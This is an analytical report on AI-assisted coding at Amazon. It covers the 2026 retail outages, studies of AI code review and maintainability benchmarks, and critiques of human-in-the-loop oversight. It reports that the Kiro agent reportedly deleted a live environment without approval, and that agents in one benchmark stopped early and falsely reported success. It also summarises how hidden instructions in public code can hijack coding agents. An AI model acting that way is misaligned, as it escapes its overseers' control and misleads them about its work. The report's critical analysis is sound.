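Reviewers may already do some of this sorting by risk. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that reviewers took longer over agents' security-related pull requests and merged 61.5% of them, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other pull requests. Reviewers may have been stricter with the security-related changes, or the agents may have done worse work on them. A team can't rely on a change's length to judge its risk, because a one-line change to an access role can do more damage than hundreds of lines of new features.

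### From more code to more releases

A team short of reviewers can also make changes wait, which slows the team down but keeps the check in place. There is some evidence that this happens. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to merge, after allowing for size.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for the same kind of delay among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier and compared how their output changed. With all the available tools, including autonomous agents, developers made 180% more commits and opened about 150% more pull requests. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the numbered versions that users can install.

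Their explanation is that human effort limits output. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is low, at 0.25. If A is the amount of code arriving at a stage, H is the human effort there, and the two have equal weight (a simplification), the stage's output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling the code without adding human effort raises output by only 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

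The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. Demirer and colleagues did not observe reviewers, and releases might also lag because much of the extra code has little value. They found more new apps in most of the app stores they examined, but no increase in total use. Their data also leave out most software that companies build for internal use. Still, the findings give some reason to doubt that most AI-written code goes into use unchecked, since much of it is held back between writing and release.

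### How many defects reviewers find

Cornwall expected overwhelmed testers to turn to AI, and the company in He and colleagues' paper did so on a large scale. Whether this is safe depends on what AI reviewers catch compared with human reviewers.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 real bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged and missed the other half, which were fixed later. The researchers gave AI reviewers each original change without telling them that it contained a bug.

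The five highest-ranked comments from the best model, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs. The model found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Together, the reviewers and the model would have caught 82.1%. The reviewers alone score 50% because the researchers chose equal numbers of caught and missed bugs, so this figure doesn't measure the share of all bugs that human reviewers find.

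Two results are less encouraging for a company like Amazon. The AI reviewers did worse on larger changes, and their performance fell by up to 25.5% on one large company's private code. Fewer of the bugs in that code were visible in the changed lines, and finding the rest often required knowledge of the wider system. Adding an AI reviewer may also help people less than the combined score implies. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which experts who received AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

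AI reviewers did far worse in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), which looked at reviews of changes to the text files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns about these changes. Three AI reviewers given the same changes raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of those concerns. The scoring was strict, since the AI had to make the same point as the person. The AI reviewers also commented more on formatting and broken references, while people commented more on whether something was missing, untrue or unnecessary.

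These results are compatible, because a bug can often be recognised from the code, while deciding whether a rule should exist requires knowing what the team wants. But none of these studies measures how many defects people find in AI-written code. The bugs Yang and colleagues studied date from 2015 to 2026, so many predate coding agents. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in their files but did not score whether participants found them.

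AWS says that neither automated tests, which give the same result each time, nor AI review against a written specification catches everything, so it recommends combining them. It also recommends a targeted review of the proposed changes. An AI reviewer looking only for bugs could still have approved the December deletion, because the question was whether to delete the environment at all.

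## The March 2026 retail outages and Amazon's tighter code checks

On 10 March 2026, the Financial Times followed its February report with a second article about AI and outages at Amazon, this time on the company's shopping site rather than AWS. Commentators soon cited the two articles together as evidence that AI-written code needs more human review. The retail outages did far more damage than the loss of Cost Explorer, but the evidence that AI caused them is weaker, and nothing suggests that an agent was acting on its own.

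### The briefing note

The March report was about a weekly meeting of Amazon's retail technology staff, called "This Week in Stores Tech". Dave Treadwell, then the senior vice president in charge of the shopping site's technology, had emailed staff that "the availability of the site and related infrastructure has not been good recently", according to Fortune (2026), which relayed the article the next day. Tom's Hardware reported that he planned a "deep dive into some of the issues that got us here".

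Amazon staff had identified a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and linked it to "Gen-AI assisted changes", according to a briefing note for the meeting reported in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Roytburg (2026) writes in Fortune's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the trend went back to the third quarter, presumably of 2025. Citing CNBC, Roytburg adds that Treadwell acknowledged Amazon had not fully established "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI.

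"Gen-AI assisted changes" could cover an agent that rewrites a whole service, an engineer who accepts a few lines of autocomplete, or an engineer who asks a chatbot for advice and then types the change by hand. Judging AI's role in the incidents also requires knowing how many of Amazon's changes were AI-assisted. If AI helped with half of all changes, one would expect it to have helped with about half of those that went wrong, even if it made no difference to their quality. A rise in incidents could also have other causes, such as Amazon's job cuts.

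The reference to AI disappeared from the note before the meeting. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* and a later article in Fortune (2026), published on 18 March, credit CNBC with reporting this. Roytburg credits the Financial Times and writes that the newspaper saw both versions of the note.

Amazon has not explained the deletion. Someone may have checked the incidents and decided the line was wrong, or may have worried it would embarrass the company if it leaked. The original wording is still some evidence, because its writers presumably had access to incident records and were addressing colleagues rather than the press. But people often draft agendas quickly, before investigations are finished, so the line is much weaker evidence than a postmortem.

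Much of this detail disappeared as the story spread. Fortune quotes a post by Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant, saying that "Amazon is holding a mandatory meeting about AI breaking its systems". Elon Musk replied to the post, "Proceed with caution." Amazon said it was the regular weekly meeting. Both descriptions could be partly right, since a company can use a routine meeting to discuss an unusual problem.

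### The outages of 2 and 5 March

Business Insider obtained internal documents with figures for two of the outages. On 2 March, Amazon's site showed shoppers incorrect delivery times, and the company lost about 120,000 orders across its marketplaces worldwide. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports about 1.6 million errors in the same incident. Amazon's documents listed its AI assistant, Amazon Q, as a primary contributor.

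The outage on 5 March was much larger. For about six hours from around 2 pm Eastern time, shoppers could not check out, open their accounts or see prices. According to Insurance Journal (2026), complaints on Downdetector, a website where users report faults, peaked at about 22,000 and had fallen below 650 by the evening. Those complaints greatly understate the damage, since Business Insider's documents show that orders in North America fell by 99% and that Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, although some shoppers presumably bought the same things later.

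Amazon said at the time that the problem was "related to a software code deployment". According to the internal documents, the change had skipped the company's formal approval process. There is no evidence that AI was involved.

Amazon lost about 6.4 million orders in the two outages, about 2% of them in the one with a documented link to AI. An argument that blames AI-assisted coding for millions of lost orders therefore relies almost entirely on an outage with no known link to AI. Roytburg, following the Financial Times, counts four high-severity incidents that week, but there are no public figures for the others.

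The 5 March outage does resemble the Kiro outage in one respect. In both cases, a change reached a live system without the approval Amazon would normally expect. That is a reason to ask why engineers could bypass the process, whether or not they were using AI.

### Amazon's second rebuttal

Amazon replied on 11 March with another post correcting the Financial Times. Amazon wrote that the meeting had reviewed a few unrelated incidents from a single week, all in its retail systems and none involving AWS. It said only one incident had involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki", and that none had involved AI-written code.

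Amazon's reply is compatible with most of what the newspaper had reported from the briefing note. The note covered a trend over several months, while Amazon was counting the incidents of one week. Also, an engineer who acts on an AI assistant's advice has made an AI-assisted change, even if AI wrote none of the code. Amazon did not say how many of the earlier incidents had involved AI, so it did not answer the claim about a longer trend.

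Amazon's claim that even the one incident had a cause "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept. Amazon reasoned that its systems had let an engineer's mistake affect more than it should have. That may explain why the mistake did so much damage, but the engineer made it after receiving bad advice from an AI tool. Quinn wrote that this was "not the defense Amazon thinks it is". The incident was probably the 2 March outage, in which case Amazon's own staff had also called Amazon Q a primary contributor to it.

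An engineer could have found the same outdated page without AI and made the same mistake. But a wiki page usually shows when it was last edited, and the surrounding text may suggest that a passage is old. An assistant that condenses the page into a direct answer can omit these clues, so the engineer has less reason to doubt the answer. Amazon said it had addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance, which would help prevent this mistake whether the next engineer consults the wiki or the assistant.

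Roytburg quotes the post as blaming advice from "an agent", but Amazon wrote "an AI tool". Under either wording, a person acted on the software's advice. The December failure was of a different kind, because Kiro itself ran the commands, according to the Financial Times's sources.

Amazon also complained that other outlets kept repeating false claims "even after the Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions", but it did not say which ones. Amazon disputed the role of AI-written code, the involvement of AWS and the existence of new approval rules, and the correction could have concerned any of these. Its complaint is therefore not a reason to discard any particular part of the March report.

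### Three rules that coverage often merges

By mid-March, journalists had connected three different approval rules with Amazon's outages. They applied to different engineers and different kinds of work.

| Rule | Where it applied | What needed approval | AI work only? | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review for production access | AWS | Access to live systems | No | Announced it in February |
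| Senior sign-off | Retail technology | AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | Yes | Denied that it existed |
| 90-day "code safety reset" | About 335 critical retail systems | Code changes, by two reviewers | No | Did not mention it in the March post |

Amazon introduced peer review for production access after the Kiro outage, and that rule has no known connection with the retail site. Reports about the March meeting describe the other two rules.

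The senior sign-off is the only one of these rules specific to AI, and the only one Amazon denies. According to Fortune's account of the March report, Treadwell wrote that Amazon would use the meeting partly to introduce new guardrails, including a requirement that junior and mid-level engineers get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder reported that the rule was already in force. Amazon denied that it had introduced "new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools".

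Treadwell may have planned a rule that Amazon then dropped, narrowed or never imposed across the whole retail organisation. A narrower rule would be consistent with Amazon's statement to Canadian Occupational Safety, in which the company denied only that these engineers need a senior colleague's approval for every AI-assisted change. The wording on Amazon's own site is broader and, read literally, conflicts with the 90-day reset, which imposed new approvals on everyone who changed a critical system, including those who used AI. Amazon presumably meant that no new rule applied to AI users in particular. The senior sign-off is best treated as a reported plan, because nobody has shown that Amazon put it into effect.

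Such a rule would also have been difficult to enforce, because someone has to know that a change is AI-assisted before sending it to a senior engineer. That is easy to tell when an agent opens the pull request under its own name. But if an engineer reads an assistant's answer and then makes the change by hand, as may have happened in the wiki incident, the edit would look like any other, and Amazon would have to rely on the engineer to mention the assistant.

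### The 90-day reset

The 90-day reset avoided this difficulty by covering changes regardless of how engineers had produced them. It applied to the systems Amazon calls Tier-1, which directly affect customers when they order or pay. Roytburg, citing CNBC, reports that Treadwell described the aim as "controlled friction" in the most critical parts of the retail business.

Under the reset, two people had to review a change, probably one more than in Amazon's normal process. Canadian Occupational Safety reports that engineers also had to document their changes in an internal tool and comply with automated reliability checks, while Amazon worked on more lasting safeguards.

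A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same faults. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of serious faults. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). But suppose 20% of faults are invisible to the whole team, perhaps because everyone relies on the same outdated wiki page, and each reviewer independently misses a quarter of the rest. One reviewer still misses 40% overall, but two miss 25%, because the second can't catch the faults that are invisible to everyone.

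These numbers are invented, but such a blind spot could matter in a case like the wiki incident. A reviewer who remembered that the system had changed would probably have caught the error, but one who looked up the same page would have found that it supported the engineer's plan. Seniority may help, which is one argument for the sign-off that Amazon denies introducing. However, a senior engineer from another team might know less about the system than a junior one who works on it every day.

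A second reviewer would not have prevented the 5 March outage if the engineer could still have skipped the approval process. The reset's required record and automated checks are more useful against that failure, provided that Amazon's software blocks the release of any change that lacks them. If Amazon relies on engineers to comply, someone in a hurry can still skip both reviews. The public accounts do not make clear how strictly Amazon enforced the new steps.

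Neither kind of review limits how far a mistake spreads once it gets through. Amazon attributed the wiki incident to systems that let one error have too broad an effect. The direct remedy is to release a change to a small share of customers first and stop automatically if orders drop. A program should easily detect a 99% drop, so a staged release might have contained the 5 March failure even if nobody had reviewed the change. This would have worked only if the change had gone through the staged-release system.

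If the 90 days began in mid-March, they ended in mid-June. It is not publicly known whether Amazon then lifted the two-reviewer rule, extended it or replaced it with something permanent. Treadwell has since changed jobs. In a memo to employees, Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, announced with Brown and Treadwell that Treadwell would take over AWS's computing and machine learning services on 1 August. GeekWire reported the move in mid-July. Garman praised him for driving "a culture of operational excellence". The memo does not mention the outages or the reset. The move suggests that Amazon did not hold the outages against Treadwell, but it does not show whether the extra reviews worked.

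To judge that, one would need to know how many incidents these systems had, and how many changes engineers made, before, during and after the reset. Extra friction tends to reduce the number of changes. If engineers released half as many, Amazon might have had about half as many failures even if the second reviewers had caught nothing. A fall in incidents per change would be better evidence, though that could also happen if engineers put off their riskiest work until the rule expired.

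### The lesson about humans in the loop

Several commentators concluded that Amazon had removed people from its engineering process and was now bringing them back. Roytburg's article makes this point in its headline, discusses the outages alongside Amazon's job cuts, and concludes that the company "has found itself in need of more humans in the process". The Decoder's headline described senior engineers as a "human filter". Canadian Occupational Safety called the reset a large experiment in "re-introducing human and procedural checks into AI-accelerated development".

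Jon Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, made the fullest version of the argument in Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. He states as fact that Amazon introduced senior reviews for AI-assisted changes, "effectively putting humans back in the loop". He quotes Amazon's account of the wiki incident but does not mention that Amazon denied introducing the reviews. Without the reviews, the argument loses its best evidence that Amazon changed course on AI specifically, and only a temporary rule about critical systems remains.

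Iwry attributes the failure to language models predicting text without understanding the world. Iwry argues that they cannot foresee the consequences of their actions, so they need extensive human oversight in complex systems. As support, Iwry cites SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real code bases, and reports that the best models score about 42% to 46%.

That test has little bearing on the wiki incident. By Amazon's account, the AI tool did not have to fix any code, and an engineer decided to act on its advice. The tool was working from a real page that was out of date. Iwry calls the advice a "wiki hallucination", but that word normally means something a model has made up. A more capable model might have noticed signs of the page's age or compared it with the running system. With nothing else to consult, it could still have given the wrong answer, and so could a person who understood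 the world perfectly well.

The wiki incident is also a poor example of an AI acting without human involvement. An engineer decided what to do and did it, and the AI tool took no action that anyone could have approved or blocked. An additional authorisation prompt would have gone to the same engineer, who already believed the tool's advice.

Iwry could reply that the engineer was too close to the task and that someone else should provide oversight. The commentary does recommend senior review of AI-assisted changes where revenue, compliance or customers are at stake. That is reasonable, but peer review depends on the second person having the time and knowledge to find the mistake. Iwry's recommendations to make agents cite up-to-date sources and to simulate failures before deployment fit Amazon's account better. Citations could have exposed the old page, and simulations would help a company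 learn how far the damage from a failure could spread.

Roytburg argues more broadly that AI has not reduced the workload of the workers who remain. The article cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, which makes work-monitoring software. It found that time spent on email and messaging more than doubled after people adopted AI tools, while uninterrupted work fell by 9%. If this also happened at Amazon, it would be a problem for review, because reading a change carefully takes uninterrupted time. But the analysis isn't about Amazon's retail engineers, and it doesn't measure how many faults reviewers miss.

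The lesson fits the Kiro outage more closely, since an agent reportedly deleted a live environment without a second person's approval. Brent Ellis, an analyst at Forrester, told Tech Brew that a person acts with an understanding of the overall environment, while an AI "will use whatever resources it has access to" to reach its goal. That fairly describes what the newspaper's sources said Kiro did, but not the retail incident, in which a person with that understanding acted on the advice. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research was more cautious and said that "the bar for AI code is the human error rate", but Amazon has published no figures for that comparison.

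No known event at Amazon combined the large losses of the retail outages with the autonomous agent of the Kiro outage, but some accounts merge the two stories. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, attributes outages at both the online store and AWS to inadequate review of AI-generated code. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and says it does not represent the organisation's official views. Tech Brew wrote that Kiro "took down AWS for 13 hours", but only Cost Explorer had failed. Fortune's article of 18 March placed the retail incidents and the Kiro outage side by side to argue that companies are pushing engineers to produce more AI code, often without proper oversight.

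The March report on the retail outages also prompted a warning from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, and an op-ed in Military Times about the human in the loop. Neither was a response to the February report on Kiro.

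## Gary Marcus on maintaining AI-written code

Marcus worried that code can work when a team releases it and still be hard to maintain, a problem that may appear long after reviewers have approved the change. Maintenance means fixing faults, adding features and keeping up with changes in other software for as long as people use the code. In his newsletter, he wrote that writing code is one thing, debugging it is another, and maintaining it "a year or a decade later" is harder still. This implies that generative AI helps most with the writing. He wrote that AI may come to write most code, but that companies will need "humans to fix the mess" for a long time.

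Marcus wrote the post around 10 March 2026, since he says the Financial Times had "just" published the March report. He also cites two of his earlier warnings and a new study of how well AI maintains code.

### The earlier warnings

One of them is *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork's Kevin Roose*, which Marcus published on 2 March 2025. Roose, a New York Times columnist, had described building small apps by asking AI for them, including one that suggests lunches from a photograph of a fridge. Marcus replied with almost the same sentence about writing, debugging and maintaining code. He argued that getting a program 80% right is often easy but the last 20% is very hard, and that big projects would need experienced software architects for at least another decade or two.

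That warning was mostly about people who can't program. Roose had never written a line of code, so he would have been stuck if the lunch app had stopped working. Amazon's engineers can read and fix code, so the warning applies to them only if AI-written code is also hard for professionals to maintain.

Marcus gave the other warning, about security, in August 2025 with Hamiel, a researcher at the security company Kudelski Security. In *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare* (Marcus and Hamiel, 2025), they argued that coding agents read text from strangers, such as public code, and may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in it. Agents often have wide access, so a successful attack can do great damage. Authorisation prompts offer limited protection, because a developer in a hurry may approve a change without reading it, as people do with terms of service. Marcus and Hamiel thought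 the best defence was to avoid coding agents, but they recommended less autonomy and narrower permissions for developers who use them anyway.

No public account suggests that an attacker was involved in Amazon's outages. But Marcus and Hamiel also mentioned users who had lost databases simply because agents are unreliable, and their advice on permissions would have applied directly to the role Kiro used. Their article therefore fits the December outage better than the argument about maintenance does.

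### How SWE-CI tests maintenance

The study in Marcus's post is *SWE-CI* (2026), by Chen, Xu and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University and the Chinese technology company Alibaba. It introduces a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. In most coding benchmarks, an agent receives one request and its code passes or fails the tests. A clumsy fix and a well-designed one can get the same score, because nobody has to build on either.

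Chen and colleagues built their tasks from the histories of public Python projects. Each task pairs an earlier version of a project with a later one, and the AI has to change the earlier version until it passes the later version's tests. They considered only projects with at least three years of active maintenance, and chose periods in which the outside software the project relied on had not changed. They kept 100 of the 137 usable pairs, favouring those with the most time and the most commits between the two versions. On average, the original developers had taken 233 days and 71 commits to get from one version to the other.

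The AI works in rounds. In each round, an "architect" agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a "programmer" agent changes the code to meet them, and the benchmark runs the tests again. This repeats until all the tests pass or the agents have used 20 rounds. Each round starts from the code the previous one left, so a bad early decision can make later work harder.

Each round's score compares the number of tests the AI's code passes at that point (n) with the number passed by the starting version (n₀) and by the later human version (n*). The score is (n − n₀)/(n* − n₀) if the AI has made progress, and (n − n₀)/n₀ if its code passes fewer tests than the starting version did. For example, if the starting version passes 100 tests and the later human version passes 150, an AI whose code passes 130 scores 0.6, and one whose code passes 90 scores −0.1.

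The researchers combine the rounds into an "EvoScore", the weighted average Σγⁱaᵢ / Σγⁱ, where aᵢ is the score in round i. A γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight, which rewards agents whose early work leaves room for later progress. If one agent scores 0.6 in each of three rounds and another scores 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, their plain averages are equal, but with γ = 2 the first gets 0.6 and the second gets 0.77.

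Counting passed tests can hide damage, because an agent that fixes ten tests and breaks ten others has the same total as before. Chen and colleagues therefore also counted regressions, in which a test that passed before a change fails after it. Most models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two models, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus series, avoided them in more than half. Most models also finished more than half of the tasks with some tests still failing.

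### The summary that Marcus quoted

Marcus described these results by quoting a post on X by Chris Laub, who wrote that Alibaba had tested 18 AI agents on "100 real codebases, spanning 233 days each" and that they "failed spectacularly". According to Laub, AI completely collapses at "maintaining code for 8 months without breaking everything".

The numbers come from the paper, but the summary misdescribes them. The paper used 100 tasks from 68 projects. The 233 days are the average time the human developers took, and no AI maintained any code for eight months. The researchers added a note to the *SWE-CI* dataset page clarifying that the figure is not the experiment's running time and that models may recover from a regression in a later round.

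"Breaking everything" is also wrong, since one broken test is enough to count as a regression. Over many rounds, even a fairly careful agent will probably break something. If an agent caused a regression in one round out of ten, independently each time, it would finish only 12% of 20-round tasks without one (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Even a human team that broke a test in one commit out of fifty would get through 71 commits without a regression only 24% of the time. These error rates are invented, but they show that an agent can score low by breaking tests only occasionally.

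The agents were also told not to run any tests themselves, whereas a coding agent at work would normally run the tests, see any failures and try again before submitting its change. Every regression in the benchmark is a failed test, so a release pipeline like Amazon's, which runs tests automatically, should catch that kind of fault before customers see it, but the regressions that cause outages are those that no test covers.

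The paper still supports a weaker version of Marcus's claim. Models that could make progress on a project's new requirements often broke something that already worked, and these faults take time to find and fix.

Marcus added that "some of the latest systems have done better than earlier ones", which understates the trend. Chen and colleagues found that newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and that models from 2026 made much larger gains.

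### Amazon as an example

Marcus countered his own concession by arguing that even a few errors can be "deadly" in mission-critical systems, "As Amazon is discovering in the real-world." But neither of Amazon's problems is known to involve old AI-written code that had become hard to maintain.

In December, Kiro reportedly deleted an environment, which would have caused an outage regardless of the quality of the code in it. Amazon had released Kiro's preview only five months earlier, so any code Kiro wrote had had very little time to age. Amazon says that none of the shopping site incidents it reviewed in March involved AI-written code. Even if that is wrong, a change that fails on release is a failure of writing, testing or review rather than maintenance. The closest thing to a maintenance failure in Amazon's account is the outdated internal wiki page.

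The blog post *Uptime golf* (2026) is more careful. It says that people who use AI code uncritically are building up technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later work slower. But it also calls "vibe coding" a "knee-jerk bogeyman" when people blame it for outages that have simpler explanations.

Amazon has not published the data needed to show that it has a maintenance problem. The data would have to identify which code failed, how old it was and whether AI wrote it. It would also have to compare AI-written code with code of similar age and difficulty written by people, including how often each fails and how long engineers take to change it.

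### Is AI-written code harder to build on?

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, ran a controlled version of this comparison. They took tasks from four benchmarks and removed the contents of the functions that each task would affect, leaving only the functions' names and inputs. An agent then rewrote the missing code. The researchers kept its version only if it passed the project's existing tests, so that it did the same job as the human original. They then gave an agent the benchmark task twice, starting once from the human code and once from the agent-written code.

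The tests covered four models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did worse when building on agent code than on human code. The largest gap was for the Chinese model GLM 4.7, which completed 45% of tasks on human code and 32% on agent code. The gap was usually smaller, as when Claude fell from 72% to 67% on one set of bug fixes. On average, the disadvantage was about 4 percentage points for bug fixes, 6 for new features and 8 for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does.

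Each model attempted each task only once, so some of the differences are due to chance. But chance alone should produce about as many successes with one version as with the other. In the 454 cases where a model succeeded with one version and failed with the other, it succeeded with the human code 64% of the time.

This is good evidence that agents' code was somewhat harder to extend, at least for other agents. But it covers only one follow-up change, and Patel and colleagues did not ask people to make it. The tests also came from the original projects, so they may favour code that follows the human authors' unstated habits. The models in the study are now well behind the best available.

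Unexpectedly, subtle differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were better predictors of which tasks would go wrong than standard measures of code quality. For instance, one version of a function might reject an empty address while another silently accepts it. Both could pass the existing tests but behave differently once a new feature depends on them. The standard measures, such as the number of possible paths through a function, mostly failed to predict which tasks would go wrong.

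This weakens another finding in the *SWE-CI* paper. Chen and colleagues report that human solutions scored higher than AI solutions on a "maintainability index", a standard formula for code quality, and that the AI changed fewer lines. They interpret the extra human lines as deliberate investment in good structure. But they told the programmer agent to make only necessary changes and not to expand the scope of its work, which may partly explain why it changed fewer lines. The human developers may also have spent some of their 233 days on work that the tests did not measure.

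The evidence on duplication and rework is suggestive but not conclusive. Patel and colleagues cite several large analyses of GitHub from 2025 and 2026, which found that duplicated code and churn (code rewritten or deleted soon after it is added) have risen as developers have adopted AI assistants. The timing fits Marcus's argument, but other habits changed in the same years, and some churn is harmless. For example, a developer who can easily produce three rough versions and throw two away will create a lot of churn.

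On the other hand, reverts did not become more common at the company studied by He and colleagues. But the study followed the company for less than a year after its engineers began trying to double their output, so it provides little evidence about code that is several years old.

*Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) describes start-up founders and technology chiefs who find that AI makes it easy to begin a project but produces bloated code that slows the team down later. Dax Raad, who created the coding agent OpenCode, warned his own team that agents discourage refactoring. His warning deserves some weight because he has an interest in people using such tools.

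Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* describes an engineer who switched enthusiastically to Claude Code but went back to writing most code by hand after AI-built features crashed the company's product twice. Some readers replied that their own AI-written programs had run for months with no more trouble than human code. Several of them were working on new projects, while a reader who struggled was working on complicated reinsurance software. Developers on a new project can organise the code to suit an agent, and the project has little history for the agent to misunderstand.

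### Could agents maintain the code themselves?

Marcus assumed that people would have to fix the mess. A reader joked under his post that nobody would need to, because in ten years someone could "vibe the new version from scratch" in a couple of hours. The serious version of this reply is that if agents keep improving, they will repair or replace code that today's agents wrote badly.

In a well-known objection quoted by Willison (2025), the programmer Steve Krouse wrote that if you don't understand your code, asking AI to fix it is "like paying off credit card debt with another credit card". The comparison fits an agent whose repairs create as many problems as they solve. But a borrower can sensibly move a debt to a card with a much lower interest rate, and a better agent may be able to repair a worse one's code with little trouble. How well the comparison holds therefore depends on how good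 agents have become.

Coding agents have become very good at single repairs. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved 97% of the benchmark's tasks by September 2026. In each task, an agent has to fix one reported problem in an existing project.

Coding agents do much worse over a series of changes. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested nine leading models on 69 projects, each with 5 to 15 steps. Each step is a large request with a time limit of two to four hours, and it starts from the code the agent produced in the previous step. In one project, the agent writes an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for version 5.1 of the Lua programming language, then upgrades it through each version to 5.5. In another, the agent moves an old web application through successive releases of its framework. Most steps also test earlier features, so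 an agent usually can't succeed if it breaks them while adding new ones.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 18.5% of its attempts. It completed 31.9% of the projects at least once in four attempts. Thirty-eight of the 69 projects were not completed by any model.

Part of this gap arises because the projects average about eight steps and an agent has to get every step fully right. With a 97% success rate per step, it would complete about 78% of such projects. A rate of a little over 80% would produce the 18.5%, if the steps were equally hard and independent. The steps are also far bigger than the repairs in SWE-bench Verified. In 18 of the projects, the agent has to make a library run faster than the benchmark's own reference solution, which is a demanding standard for maintenance. The result shows that, in late 2026, a company can't give the best agents a long series of major changes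 and expect all of them to work, but for these reasons it doesn't show that agents' code decays quickly.

A more worrying finding is that failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. A company that relies on agents for maintenance would therefore need an independent way to tell whether the work is finished.

Rewriting the code from scratch has the same difficulty. Zeng and colleagues could grade each step because they had a published specification, a record of the old program's behaviour or some other reliable standard. Many companies have no such standard for their own software. The old code may be the only complete account of what the program does, including odd behaviour that customers depend on. A company that keeps thorough specifications and tests, as Amazon encourages Kiro's users to do, is much better placed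 to let an agent replace the code.

### What a reviewer can't see in one change

Peer review is poorly suited to finding maintenance problems, because a reviewer judges one change at a time. For example, an agent might add a date filter to a shop's order page and write a small function to read dates, although the program already has one. The change is short and works, so the reviewer approves it. Over the next few months, the agent does the same for refunds and deliveries. When the shop expands to a country that writes dates in a different order, an engineer corrects three of the four functions but doesn't know about the one for deliveries. The program then misreads some delivery dates, although each approval was defensible given the change under review.

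A reviewer who knows the whole program might have noticed the first duplicate. This is a reason to keep experienced people in code review even if AI reviewers become better at finding bugs. Marc Brooker of AWS values code review for improving a program's design, which affects how easy the program is to change later. The results from Patel and colleagues also suggest checking how new code handles bad inputs and errors.

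But some problems appear only when someone tries to make the next change. A team could look for them by reviewing a whole part of the program every few months and recording how long changes to it take and how often they break something. If those figures get worse in the parts agents wrote and stay steady elsewhere, the team has the kind of evidence Marcus's post lacks.

Approving code changes may also not prepare people to fix problems in the code. One of Newport's readers, a former engineering manager, used an AI model to fix a difficult bug in an unfamiliar part of a project. The reader spent several days checking the code, and it easily passed a strict peer review. A week later, the reader could barely explain the fix to their manager.

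## The Military Times case against the human in the loop

In a Military Times op-ed published on 26 March 2026, Mikey Dickerson argued that people who only check a machine's work gradually lose the ability to judge it. He called a person whose sole function is to approve a machine's actions "not a safeguard but a design failure".

Dickerson spent eight years at Google as a site reliability engineer, keeping its services running, according to his biography at FWD50, a conference on digital government. He then helped lead the rescue of HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, and became the first administrator of the US Digital Service, which brought technologists into government. He is now a partner at Layer Aleph, a crisis engineering firm.

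His op-ed opens with Amazon's March meeting about outages on its shopping site. Dickerson writes that AI-assisted coding tools "apparently" caused them, though only the smaller of the two best-documented outages has a known link to AI. He doesn't mention Kiro. He then claims more generally that organisations are putting AI into critical systems faster than they can learn how it fails, and turns to armed forces, where failures do more harm. When organisations do consider the risk, he writes, they reassure themselves that a human in the loop will catch mistakes in time.

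Dickerson thinks the approver stops paying attention first, because nobody can concentrate on a job that is mostly doing nothing. Over time the approver also loses the skill needed to recognise a bad decision, leaving "the appearance of oversight rather than the reality".

He anticipates the objection that AI is too new for old lessons to apply. He accepts that its behaviour is unusually unpredictable, but points out that it is still software inside a system of people, procedures and machines. He adds that engineers have studied for decades how such systems fail. His main example is a radiotherapy machine from the 1980s.

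### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, supplied eleven of the machines to hospitals in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' records.

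In March 1986, an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons, then corrected the letter within a few seconds. The radiation machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a software flaw made it miss corrections during most of that time. One part of the program positioned the equipment for electrons while another kept the settings for X-rays, which need about 100 times as much beam current. The patient's prescribed dose was 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second.

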